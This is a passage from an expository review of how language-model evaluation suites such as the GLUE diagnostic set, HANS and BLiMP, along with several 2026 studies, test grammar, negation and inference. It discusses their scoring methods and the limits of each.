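- Lexical semantics (368 examples) concerns word meaning. "I have found a unicorn" entails that a unicorn exists, while "I am looking for a unicorn" need not.
- Predicate-argument structure (424) concerns who did what to whom. "Jake broke the vase" entails "The vase broke" but not "Jake broke".
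- Logic (364) covers negation, conditionals, quantifiers and the like. "I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels" but not "I have no pets".
- Knowledge (284) covers common sense and facts about the world.

These numbers add up to more than 1,100 because an example can belong to several categories. Wang and colleagues did not take the categories from any particular linguistic theory, and they wrote that the categories were debatable.

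GLUE's diagnostic set uses sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, each chosen because it could easily be made to illustrate a particular phenomenon. Each sentence was edited in two ways to produce a pair. The edits were as small as possible, so that the two sentences shared most of their words and structure and a system could not score well by measuring overlap. Each pair was then labelled twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise, so 550 pairs gave 1,100 examples. Of the labels, 42 percent are entailment, 35 percent neutral and 23 percent contradiction.

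Where possible, GLUE's diagnostic dataset includes several pairs with different labels made from one source sentence. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in a survey of diagnostic datasets, reproduce a group based on "Everyone has a set of principles to live by". That sentence entails the version with "someone" and contradicts the version with "no one". The dataset lists the group's source as "Artificial", so not every sentence came from real text.

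The labels also depend on conventions. "John gave Gary a dollar" and "Gary gave John a dollar" contradict each other if they describe the same event, but both can be true if the dollar went back and forth. According to AL Jallad and colleagues, GLUE's makers normally treated two verbs as describing one event only if their main participants matched. They accepted that others might disagree and suggested merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label as a remedy.

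To check for surface cues, Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, one on SNLI and one on MultiNLI. On the diagnostic set, the classifiers scored 32.7 and 36.4 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three labels. This shows that the cues a system might learn from those two datasets don't help predict labels in the diagnostic set. The check could not detect cues found only in the diagnostic set, since neither classifier trained on it. But cues learned from MultiNLI were the main concern, because GLUE applies each system's MultiNLI classifier to these examples.

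Six researchers in language processing then labelled 50 of the pairs in both directions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers disagreed on some examples, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

### The hummingbird pair

One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". When the shorter sentence is the premise, the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one that wasn't flying. If the longer sentence is the premise instead, the label is neutral, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight or may never have seen one.

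Systems that treat the removal of words as a sign of entailment get this pair wrong. This approach often works, because "I saw a hummingbird flying" does entail "I saw a hummingbird". But "never" reverses the direction of entailment, creating what linguists call a downward monotone context, where a general description can be replaced with a more specific one but not the other way around.

GLUE tags the pair with double negation and quantifiers, but a system could get both labels right without understanding "not". If "with a red throat" replaced "not flying", the labels would stay the same, because they depend only on the longer sentence describing a narrower class of birds. Another GLUE example is a stricter test. To correctly conclude from "The market is not impossible to navigate" that people can find their way around the market, a system has to recognize that the two negatives cancel.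 A tag records a feature that an example contains, but a system doesn't always need to handle that feature to answer correctly.

### How R3 scores the answers

Because the three labels are unequally common, Wang and colleagues score the diagnostic set with R3, a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient for three classes. For K classes, the standard formula is

R_K = (c × s − Σ p_k t_k) / √[(s² − Σ p_k²)(s² − Σ t_k²)]

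where s is the number of examples, c is the number the system gets right, p_k is how often it predicts class k, and t_k is how often class k is the true label. The sums run over the classes. The term Σ p_k t_k removes the credit that a system would earn by using the labels in the right proportions without looking at the sentences.

In a set of 100 examples with GLUE's proportions, 42 are entailment, 35 neutral and 23 contradiction. If a system predicts these labels 50, 30 and 20 times and gets 60 examples right, the numerator of R3 is 60 × 100 − (50 × 42 + 30 × 35 + 20 × 23) = 2,390, the denominator is √(6,200 × 6,482) ≈ 6,339, and R3 is about 0.38. A program that always answered "entailment" would have an accuracy of 42 percent but an R3 of 0 by convention. The six researchers averaged an R3 of 0.80, and the best system of 2018 scored 0.28.

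Wang and colleagues advised against comparing a model's scores on different categories. If a model scores 0.35 on predicate-argument structure and 0.20 on logic, it may be weak at logic, or the experts may have picked harder sentences for the logic category. The mixture of labels also differs, since contradictions make up 27 percent of the logic examples and only 14 percent of those on predicate-argument structure. One can compare two models' scores on logic, because both models are tested on the same examples. Small samples are still a problem, because the four categories divide into 33 finer ones, and many of these can have only a few dozen examples.

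### Recasting in the Diverse NLI Collection

Hand-editing produces too few examples to train a neural network. Poliak and colleagues obtained far more by recasting, which means turning examples annotated for another task into NLI pairs. They recast 13 datasets covering seven phenomena into 570,459 pairs.

Event factuality, the question of whether an event happened, shows how this works. Three existing datasets contained sentences in which annotators had marked whether each event took place. Poliak and colleagues kept each sentence as the premise and filled in two templates as hypotheses:

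- The [event] happened.
- The [event] did not happen.

If the annotation marks an event as having happened, the hypothesis that it happened is labeled "entailed" and the hypothesis that it did not happen is labeled "not entailed". Otherwise the labels are swapped. For example, given "Find him before he finds the dog food", a system should accept "The finding did not happen". Given "I'll need to ponder", it should reject "The pondering happened".

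The rule is easy to apply but loses some distinctions. Under it, "I'll need to ponder" also entails "The pondering did not happen", although a careful reader might say only that it had not happened yet. Another part of the collection, built from judgments about verbs such as "know", avoids this with a third hypothesis, that the event "may or may not have happened".

Templates keep the wording of the hypotheses nearly constant and leave crowd workers no chance to give away the answer through their phrasing, but they don't remove every surface cue. On event factuality, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 69 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, presumably because some kinds of event are more often reported as having happened. On named entities, where the hypothesis might be that Hong Kong is a location, the hypothesis-only model got 91.5 percent. "Hong Kong" occurs 130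 times in the training set and is a location every time. A high score on named entities is therefore only weak evidence of inference. Because they supply 56 percent of all the pairs, an average over the whole collection would mostly measure performance on the part with the strongest cues.

### Stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, chose what to test by studying errors instead of using a linguist's list. They looked for the causes of 200 errors made by a leading MultiNLI system, 100 in the matched data and 100 in the mismatched data. In the matched sample, misleading word overlap accounted for 29 percent of the errors and negation words for 13 percent. They found no obvious cause for 26 percent. They then generated large test sets for the causes that a program could reproduce.

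The competence tests require some reasoning. For antonyms, a program replaces one word with its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story". For numbers, it pairs a sentence about 350 pounds of cement with a hypothesis about "less than 750 pounds". The distraction tests attach an irrelevant true statement to an existing MultiNLI pair. Because the statement is true in all circumstances, it doesn't change the logical relation between the two sentences, and the original label still holds. One of these tests adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis to check for distraction by negation words. A noise test adds spelling mistakes.

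Naik and colleagues score all of these by accuracy. For the distraction tests, one can compare this with accuracy on the unaltered pairs, so the cause of a drop is fairly clear. Human annotators matched the official label on 91 percent of a sample with added word overlap, so the odd phrasing can't explain a large drop. The negation test shows only whether the word "not" misleads a system. A system could pass it by ignoring the added clause, even if it couldn't interpret a negation that affects the answer. On the antonym test, every official label is "contradiction", so a program that always gave that answer would score 100 percent.

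A model may fail a stress test because its training data lacked similar examples. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, describes a method for checking this, called inoculation. Researchers train the model further on a small portion of the stress test and see whether its performance recovers. If it doesn't, the model itself is the more likely cause.

### Minimal pairs in BLiMP

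*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar without asking the model any questions. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable sentence, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and it scores a point if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

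Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences requires no labelled training data. CoLA, GLUE's acceptability task, does require it, so one can't separate what a successful system already knew from what it learned from the CoLA examples. But a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Warstadt and colleagues therefore generated the pairs from templates that give both sentences the same number of vocabulary entries and let them differ in at most one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) makes a further adjustment by comparing the average probability per token, the unit of text that a model reads. Warstadt and colleagues had found that other reasonable ways of scoring made no drastic difference.

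They also asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in pairs from every set. The majority's choice matched the official answer 96.4 percent of the time, and individuals' choices matched it 88.6 percent of the time. GPT-2, the best model they tested, scored 81.5 percent.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that some sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This answers the criticism about plausibility but not the one about variety, since a model might handle a contrast in the template's word order and miss it elsewhere. BLiMP also covers fairly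 little meaning. Its quantifier pairs test whether a model prefers "No boy knew fewer than six guys" to "No boy knew at most six guys", and a model could have that preference without knowing what either sentence entails.

### Curriculum and Holmes

Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, returned to inference and extended recasting to 36 phenomena in eight categories, some of them taken from the Diverse NLI Collection. Their list runs from named entities and negation to physical common sense and reading comprehension, so it includes abilities that other researchers would count as tasks. All the examples use the NLI format. Chen and Gao first scored models without further training, using the Matthews correlation. They then ran three more checks, scored by accuracy: inoculation with 10 to 1,000 examples per label, a comparison with a hypothesis-only model, and a test of whether training on easy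 examples helps with hard ones or the reverse.

To sort examples by difficulty, they train one copy of a model on the real sentences and another on blank inputs. The usable information in an example with text x and correct label y is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ f[∅](y) + log₂ f′[x](y)

where f[∅](y) is the probability that the copy trained on blanks gives the correct label, and f′[x](y) is the probability from the copy that reads the text. If these are 0.5 and 0.9, the text is worth about 0.85 bits. Low values mark hard examples. The average for monotonicity, the property behind the hummingbird pair, was −1.57, which means that reading the sentences left the model less confident of the right answer than seeing nothing.

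In the extra checks, the inoculated model and the hypothesis-only model both reached high accuracy on a third of the phenomena, so the inoculated model's good results there may have come from surface cues. The model generalized between easy and hard examples on only eight of the 36 phenomena. On relational knowledge, it reached about 91 percent accuracy after inoculation, but a model trained on the easy half reached only 38 percent on the hard half. Chen and Gao conclude that a good score on a phenomenon's dataset doesn't show that the model has mastered the phenomenon. This also applies to the older test suites, most of which had no such check.

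In 2024, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues returned to classifier probes in *Holmes*. They reviewed 274 probing studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 models but rarely the same combinations. Even part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, had results for only 23 percent of the models. They collected 208 datasets on word structure, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse, and tested 59 models on them. For each dataset, they froze the model, trained a linear probe on its last layer and scored the probe's predictions. They checked reliability using control tasks and description length.

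Waldis and colleagues want to separate a model's grasp of language from its ability to follow instructions, since a model may fail a written question about syntax because it misunderstood the question. They report that asking models about linguistic phenomena directly gives unreliable results. They call what their probes measure "linguistic competence", Noam Chomsky's term for a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language. Given Belinkov's point about causes, that name seems too strong, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. They also found that models with 110 million parameters that read in both directions represented words more stably than models that read only from left to right, even those with 70 billion parameters, but it would be rash to infer that the smaller models understand English better.

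| Test set | What it holds fixed | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE diagnostic set | Most of the wording within a pair | R3 on three labels |
| Diverse NLI Collection | NLI format, mostly with template hypotheses | Accuracy on two labels |
| Stress tests | For distraction and noise tests, the original pair and its label | Accuracy |
| BLiMP | Sentence length and all but one vocabulary item | Share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence is more probable |
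| Curriculum | NLI format | Matthews correlation, then accuracy after further training |
| Holmes | The language model, and a linear type of probe | Performance of the probe |

### Disagreement over the categories

Test suites also categorize phenomena differently. AL Jallad and colleagues compared the categories of FraCaS, GLUE's diagnostic set, its Arabic and Chinese counterparts (ALUE and CLUE), and the specialized pairs of Bentivogli and colleagues. They found no shared names and no standard list of phenomena. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can supply, is a main category in FraCaS but a subcategory of predicate-argument structure in GLUE. Double negation is a subcategory of logic in GLUE but a main category in CLUE, which has no subcategories. GLUE and ALUE have a category for world knowledge, but FraCaS does not. Quantification is a separate category in ALUE, while GLUE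 divides quantifiers between lexical semantics and logic.

If a developer reads that one model is weak at "logic" on GLUE and another is weak at "reasoning" on a different dataset, they can't tell whether the models have the same weakness. AL Jallad and colleagues therefore ask why diagnostic datasets have no standard like the ones the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues for industry. They propose a single hierarchy of phenomena, supervised by linguists, to make results from different datasets easier to compare.

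Common category names would help people find the tests they need and notice what nobody has tested, but they would not make the scores comparable. Two sets could both have a category called "double negation", one with pairs like the hummingbird sentences and the other with pairs like the market sentence, and the same model could do well on one and badly on the other. A useful standard would also have to cover how hard the examples are and which surface cues they contain. AL Jallad and colleagues list difficulty and the range of topics among the things their comparison leaves out.

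## Do models that score well on applied tasks also handle the semantic phenomena?

In the first GLUE results, the baseline with the highest average on the nine tasks did not have the highest score on the diagnostic set. It averaged 70.0 on the tasks and scored 22 on the diagnostic set (R3 multiplied by 100), while another baseline with the same design averaged only 66.5 but scored 28. Both diagnostic scores were far below the human experts' average of 80.

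### The baselines of 2018

Wang and colleagues trained the 70.0 baseline on all nine tasks together. For the other baseline, they trained a separate copy of the network on each task.

| | Trained on all tasks together | Trained on each task separately |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 70.0 | 66.5 |
| MNLI accuracy (matched) | 74.1 | 76.9 |
| Diagnostic set, overall | 22 | 28 |
| Lexical semantics | 18 | 30 |
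| Predicate-argument structure | 26 | 35 |
| Logic | 13 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 19 | 14 |
| Double negation (part of logic) | 5 | 42 |
| Downward monotone (part of logic) | −3 | −3 |

Each system answered the diagnostic set with its MNLI classifier, and the separately trained system was better at MNLI too, so the diagnostic results don't show that practice on applied tasks makes a model worse at understanding negation. Joint training raised the average mainly through other tasks, such as STS-B, where it added almost 19 points, and RTE, where it added 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning those tasks interfered with learning MNLI. The two systems therefore ranked in the same order on the diagnostic set as on MNLI, the GLUE task most like it, but in the opposite order on the GLUE average.

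The other baselines fit this explanation. Across all 17 systems in the paper, the published diagnostic scores correlate at about 0.65 with the GLUE average and about 0.87 with matched MNLI accuracy. A few weak systems account for much of both correlations, especially one that averages word vectors and came last on all three measures. Still, systems that scored higher on GLUE in 2018 usually handled the phenomena better, though none handled them well.

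Some of the better category scores are also less impressive than they look. Most of the systems scored 70 or more on universal quantification, but Wang and colleagues read the examples and found that detecting a word such as "all" was often enough. Downward monotone contexts, like the one in the hummingbird pair, don't offer such an easy cue. The systems with attention had learned to treat deleting a word, or replacing it with a more general one, as a sign of entailment, even after words that reverse this rule.

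Poliak and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap with the Diverse NLI Collection. They trained InferSent, the sentence-vector model that is also one of GLUE's baselines, on MNLI, where it scored 70.22 percent. Then they tested it on their own data without further training. It did worst on lexico-syntactic inference, which depends on how a verb combines with the grammar around it. For example, "Jo didn't remember that she ate" implies that Jo ate, while "Jo didn't remember to eat" implies that she didn't. InferSent scored 45.3, 55.9 and 45.7 percent on the three datasets of this kind. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 50.0, 66.7 and 53.7 percent.

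MNLI's makers had said that it allowed evaluation on "nearly the full complexity of the language". Poliak and colleagues took their results as a sign that it might not. Fair performance on MNLI did not carry over to these datasets, but at least two things besides a poor grasp of verbs could explain this.

One possible reason for the low scores is a mismatch of labels. MNLI has three labels and the collection has two, so Poliak and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed". The annotators had also answered different questions. MNLI's crowd workers wrote sentences to fit a label, while annotators for one of the verb datasets judged whether an event had happened, with "maybe or maybe not" as an option. A model could apply MNLI's standard of entailment consistently and still get many of these pairs wrong. InferSent scored below 50 percent on two of the datasets.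 A model with no information about the verbs should have scored close to 50, so InferSent was probably following some rule that didn't fit the new data.

The other explanation is the templated wording. One of the verb datasets consists of sentences like "Someone knew that a particular thing happened", which hardly resemble the speech, fiction and government reports in MNLI. The same model scored only 56.5 percent, when guessing gives 50, on the collection's sentiment portion, which asks whether a person who gave a certain review liked the product. Sentiment classification is an applied task, so this low score can't come from a gap between applied tasks and aspects of meaning. A classifier trained on InferSent's sentence vectors reached 85.1 percent on film reviews in GLUE, so the low score on the recast reviews must owe a good deal to the unfamiliar format, and the scores on verbs may too.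 In line with this, InferSent did much better on all three verb datasets after further training on the collection's own examples.

### HANS

A more convincing test would predict in advance which mistakes a model will make if it has learned MNLI without learning the grammar. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one and called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models trained on MNLI use three shortcuts:

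- Lexical overlap. The model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. It would infer from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.
- Subsequence. The model assumes that a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. It would infer from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced.
- Constituent. The model assumes that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. It would infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

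All of these shortcuts usually give the right answer on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in which the lexical overlap shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could learn that such a negation signals contradiction and still use the shortcut everywhere else.

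For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. The sentences are about doctors, lawyers, judges and actors who see, call or help one another, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just for being implausible. To keep the test fair, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in the constructions the test requires. They used only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradictory pairs was often unclear.

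BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, were nearly perfect on the examples where the shortcuts work. On the examples where the shortcuts fail, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, while chance is 50 percent. BERT, which had scored about 84 percent on MNLI, wrongly accepted every inference that swaps subject and object, such as the one from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge". It did somewhat better on conjunctions, rejecting 39 percent of inferences like the one from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor".

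The format is a less plausible explanation for these results than for InferSent's. A model confused by odd sentences would make mistakes on both labels, but these models made almost all their mistakes where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. HANS is harder for people than MNLI, with crowdworkers getting 76 percent of its examples right, compared with 92 percent on MNLI in earlier work. But their errors on HANS were split about equally between the two labels, and three linguists who had not seen it before averaged 97 percent.

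BERT probably failed despite having the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cited earlier work in which the same pretrained model did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They concluded that the model had not learned from MNLI to use this distinction when drawing inferences.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" added 30,000 new HANS-like examples to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8 percent. BERT trained on the larger set did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. The two versions of BERT differed by only 0.3 points on MNLI, so a developer could not have told from MNLI accuracy alone which one could handle the HANS sentences and which mostly could not.

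The extra examples may not have taught BERT the grammar. When McCoy and colleagues left some types of sentence out of the additional training data, the model generalized to some of them but not others. For example, after training on passives that do not entail the hypothesis, it labeled every passive that does as non-entailing. The extra training helped a lot with short comparative sentences from a different dataset, but only modestly with long ones.

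### One hundred copies of BERT

The 0 percent result on swapped subjects and objects came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, checked whether it was typical by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

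The copies were almost interchangeable on MNLI's development set. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples on average. All 100 labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and 526 incorrectly. Some of the 526 have questionable labels, but others require counting or knowing how long a forearm is.

Accuracy on the simplest HANS examples, which swap subject and object, ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across the copies. Most of the variation was in one of HANS's six main categories, the examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The copies scored from 5 to 55 percent on that category and were fairly consistent on the other five.

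Some copies of BERT had partly learned to tell who called whom, so it is too strong to conclude from the earlier result that BERT cannot do this. None had learned it well, since even the best score, 66.2 percent, is not far above what guessing would give. Whether a copy learns this from MNLI training depends largely on chance, and a team that picked the copy with the best MNLI score could easily end up with one of the worst at following word order.

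Some evidence suggests that the better and worse copies had found different solutions to the task. Two models lie in the same basin if the weights of one can be gradually changed into those of the other without the error rising along the way. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that sorting the 100 copies by basin gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by this part of HANS. Both groups fit MNLI equally well, but the copies in one made some use of syntax, while those in the other treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

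### The long shadow of BERT

Better models soon replaced BERT at the top of the GLUE ranking. In 2019, people still did much better than models on the diagnostic set, even after the first claims that models had reached human-level performance. Models several generations later may not show the same gap.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that researchers often make the mistake of "underclaiming", which means implying that the best systems are less capable than they are. Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE, takes his leading example from a 2017 experiment that added distracting material to the passages in a reading-comprehension test. The best system in that experiment scored 81 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019, BERT scored 64 on the same altered version, and a newer model, XLNet, scored 69. Researchers nevertheless kept citing the 2017 result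 as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

He describes a milder form of the problem as "the long shadow of BERT". Analysis takes time, and researchers often prefer an older model whose behavior they can reproduce. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. Someone who reads such papers alongside announcements of new systems compares the weaknesses of old models with the strengths of new ones. The models can differ greatly. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's Winograd questions when given only a few examples, while DeBERTa, which researchers could have analyzed with much the same code, got 96 percent.

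Bowman also objects to how people cite test sets made up of examples that a chosen model got wrong. Every model makes some errors, so one can build a set on which any given model scores zero, and that score doesn't measure the model's ability. He mentions a paper that used results on such a set to claim that language models ignore negation. This objection doesn't quite apply to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues derived its templates from a hypothesis about shortcuts instead of collecting BERT's errors. But HANS scores don't estimate how often a model will fail on ordinary text, where sentences like those in HANS are rare.

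None of this means that newer models have mastered the phenomena. Bowman says that hype is a problem too. He argues that researchers have to test newer models before making claims about them, and the research of 2026 meets that standard unevenly.

### Negation in small open models

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) report the results closest to what Bowman warned about. They asked models to find the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the official answer is everything from "call" to "often". They gave the models ten worked examples and no instructions, and tried four answer formats. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0 percent of the time when it had to copy out the words, 69.8 percent when it had to put brackets around them, and 32.6 percent when it had to give only the last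 one. It was never right when it had to mark each unit of text with a zero or a one.

The two low scores probably reflect difficulty learning an unusual answer format more than difficulty with negation, because a model that can copy out a phrase has already found its last word. The other model the paper tested, GPT-J-6B, dates from 2021. The paper describes negation as a continuing challenge for large language models in general, but results from a model that old and a model with four billion parameters don't support so broad a claim.

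Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested a wider range of open-weight models: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma-2, Mistral-v0.1 and OLMo-2. The models had to complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and were counted as correct if they gave the right word a higher probability than a wrong alternative. They were correct 91.8 to 96.5 percent of the time without negation, but 45.2 to 57.6 percent of the time with it, which is about as often as if they had guessed.

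Zhou and colleagues also found that adding the negation made the right answer more probable relative to the wrong one in 95 to 98 percent of cases, but often not by enough to change the model's choice. They traced part of the problem to attention components in the later layers, which favor words that commonly go with the rest of the sentence, such as "bird" with "fly". Switching these components off raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64 and 69 percent.

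This resembles the earlier finding about BERT, which had information about subjects and objects but didn't use it on HANS. In both cases a classifier probe might well have found the property inside the model even though the model failed the test suite. The result also shows that even these small models respond to negation, but too weakly to overcome a strong association, so it is wrong to say that language models ignore it.

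Other small models do very well when the test has no strong association to overcome. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models one or three simple statements and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If John did not visit a certain place, the claim that he visited it is false, while the claim that he visited somewhere else is undetermined. Doan and colleagues describe the correct procedure with a formula. Each statement i has a polarity pᵢ, which is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negative, and the claim has a polarity p_c. A further value mᵢ is 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event, and 0 otherwise. The answer then depends on

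r = Σ mᵢ × pᵢ × p_c

When at most one statement matches the claim, r is +1 if the claim is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if its truth is undetermined. Two negatives multiply to +1, so "John did not visit" supports "John did not visit".

When given three statements, only one of which was relevant, Qwen3-8B was right 98.94 percent of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.37 percent. Doan and colleagues also tried adding or removing a "not" in a statement. In Qwen3-8B, changing the relevant statement this way shifted the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as changing an irrelevant one. This is good evidence that the model was connecting the negation to the right event and not just reacting to the word "not".

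These were among the best of the seven small open models compared. Four of the others scored below 60 percent when the claim described a different event from the statement. That failure has more to do with recognizing that a question has no answer than with negation, but a single accuracy figure for "negation NLI" would combine the two.

Results can differ just as much for one kind of model on two tests. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa directly on two NLI datasets about negation, and accuracy passed 99 percent on several parts of the test data, too high for useful comparisons. But on CondaQA, which asks questions about passages that contain a negation, their fine-tuned BERT-large got only 46.8 percent right. CondaQA groups questions about slightly altered versions of a passage, and the model answered every question correctly in only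 2.2 percent of groups. A claim that a model can or cannot handle negation therefore needs to specify the sentences and the task.

### Probability words and invented languages

Semanticists usually treat "must" and "might" as quantifiers over possibilities. Roughly, "Bob must be home" means that he is home in every possibility left open by what the speaker knows, and "Bob might be home" means that he is home in at least one. "Probably" is somewhere in between. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests whether models draw the right conclusions from these words, using 14,320 questions generated from fifteen templates. In one template, the model reads that Savir is probably going to be at the party and has to say whether he might be there. Other templates test for fallacies, such as concluding that two things will probably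 both happen because each is probable.

All the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model with a habit of saying "yes" can look competent if "yes" is often right. Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by what they call a competence floor:

floor = the lower of (accuracy when the answer is yes, accuracy when the answer is no)

A model that always answers "yes" gets 100 percent on one group and 0 on the other, so its floor is 0, while random guessing gives a floor of about 50 percent. Only 9 of the 29 models had a higher floor than random guessing. Rewording a negation without changing the question's meaning, for example from "incorrect" to "not correct", shifted accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

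The floor is a strict measure, because a model that gets 95 percent of the "yes" questions right and 45 percent of the "no" questions would fail even though it does much better than chance overall. Some of the English is also ambiguous. "Savir must be at the party" can mean that he has an obligation to be there, which would not make it probable that he will come. Even so, a model that understood the words should not reverse its answer because of a small change in the question, and ambiguity in a few templates is unlikely to account for two thirds of the models. Most of the 29 are open models, chosen so that others can repeat the tests. The few commercial ones include GPT-5.4-mini but not the full-sized GPT-5, so the count of nine is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

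Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used invented languages to test whether language models only ever match surface patterns, as these results could suggest. They described rules to the models in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules whose correct results look unlike ordinary text. A model that could only reproduce familiar word patterns should fail, because those patterns often lead to wrong answers.

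Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without its "thinking" mode, OLMo, and a version of Llama without instruction training, collecting 50 outputs from each model for each rule. Performance varied a lot between models, but at least one clearly followed each rule, and some outputs on the translation tasks matched the answer key exactly. They present this as an existence proof that some models can follow a newly stated rule even when it conflicts with familiar text, which seems the right reading. It doesn't follow that the same models correctly interpret "not" or "probably" in an ordinary sentence, where nobody has stated the rule.

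### Recent commercial models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of negation that includes two commercial models from 2026. It adds a negation to questions from six existing benchmarks, turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which almost any other city is a correct answer. If a model answers the original question correctly, the test checks whether it gives a different answer to the negated one.

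| Model | Plain questions answered correctly (%) | Answers changed under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 62.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in just over half of the cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 percent. Bowman's complaint about outdated models doesn't apply here, although both companies have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own, but its grades matched human annotators' grades about 96 percent of the time on a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, so the grading is probably not the main problem.

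The unusual wording of the questions is a bigger concern. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who received that question in a message might assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". A model trained to be helpful could do the same. The ranking in the table gives this reading some support, because Gemma 3-27B scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model in most respects. Within the Gemma family, however, larger models did better, as one would expect if the test measured a skill. Giving the same questions to people, or telling the models that the negation is intentional, would help to show whether models misread the negation or assume it is a mistake.

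Two of Yoon and colleagues' other findings are harder to explain as charity. The open models often defaulted to one answer for negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" for capitals, and they were especially likely to fail when that was the answer they had to avoid. Correcting a supposed typing error would not explain this pattern. Yoon and colleagues also found that negation weakened the retrieval of the original answer inside Gemma 3-12B even when the model still repeated it, though less than when the model answered correctly. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found in other open models. It is unknown whether it also holds for the two commercial models, because the analysis requires access to a model's weights.

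Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3-12B to give more weight to negation, using questions from only one of the six benchmarks. The share of answers it changed rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent on that benchmark and from 46.9 to 85.0 percent on the other five. Its average on four general tests, which include school mathematics problems and following instructions, went from 78.0 to 77.7. Similarly, BERT's MNLI score had barely changed when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to its training. In both experiments, the model handled one aspect of meaning very differently after training, but its score on broader tests barely changed.

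## How much grammar and meaning do the applied tasks require?

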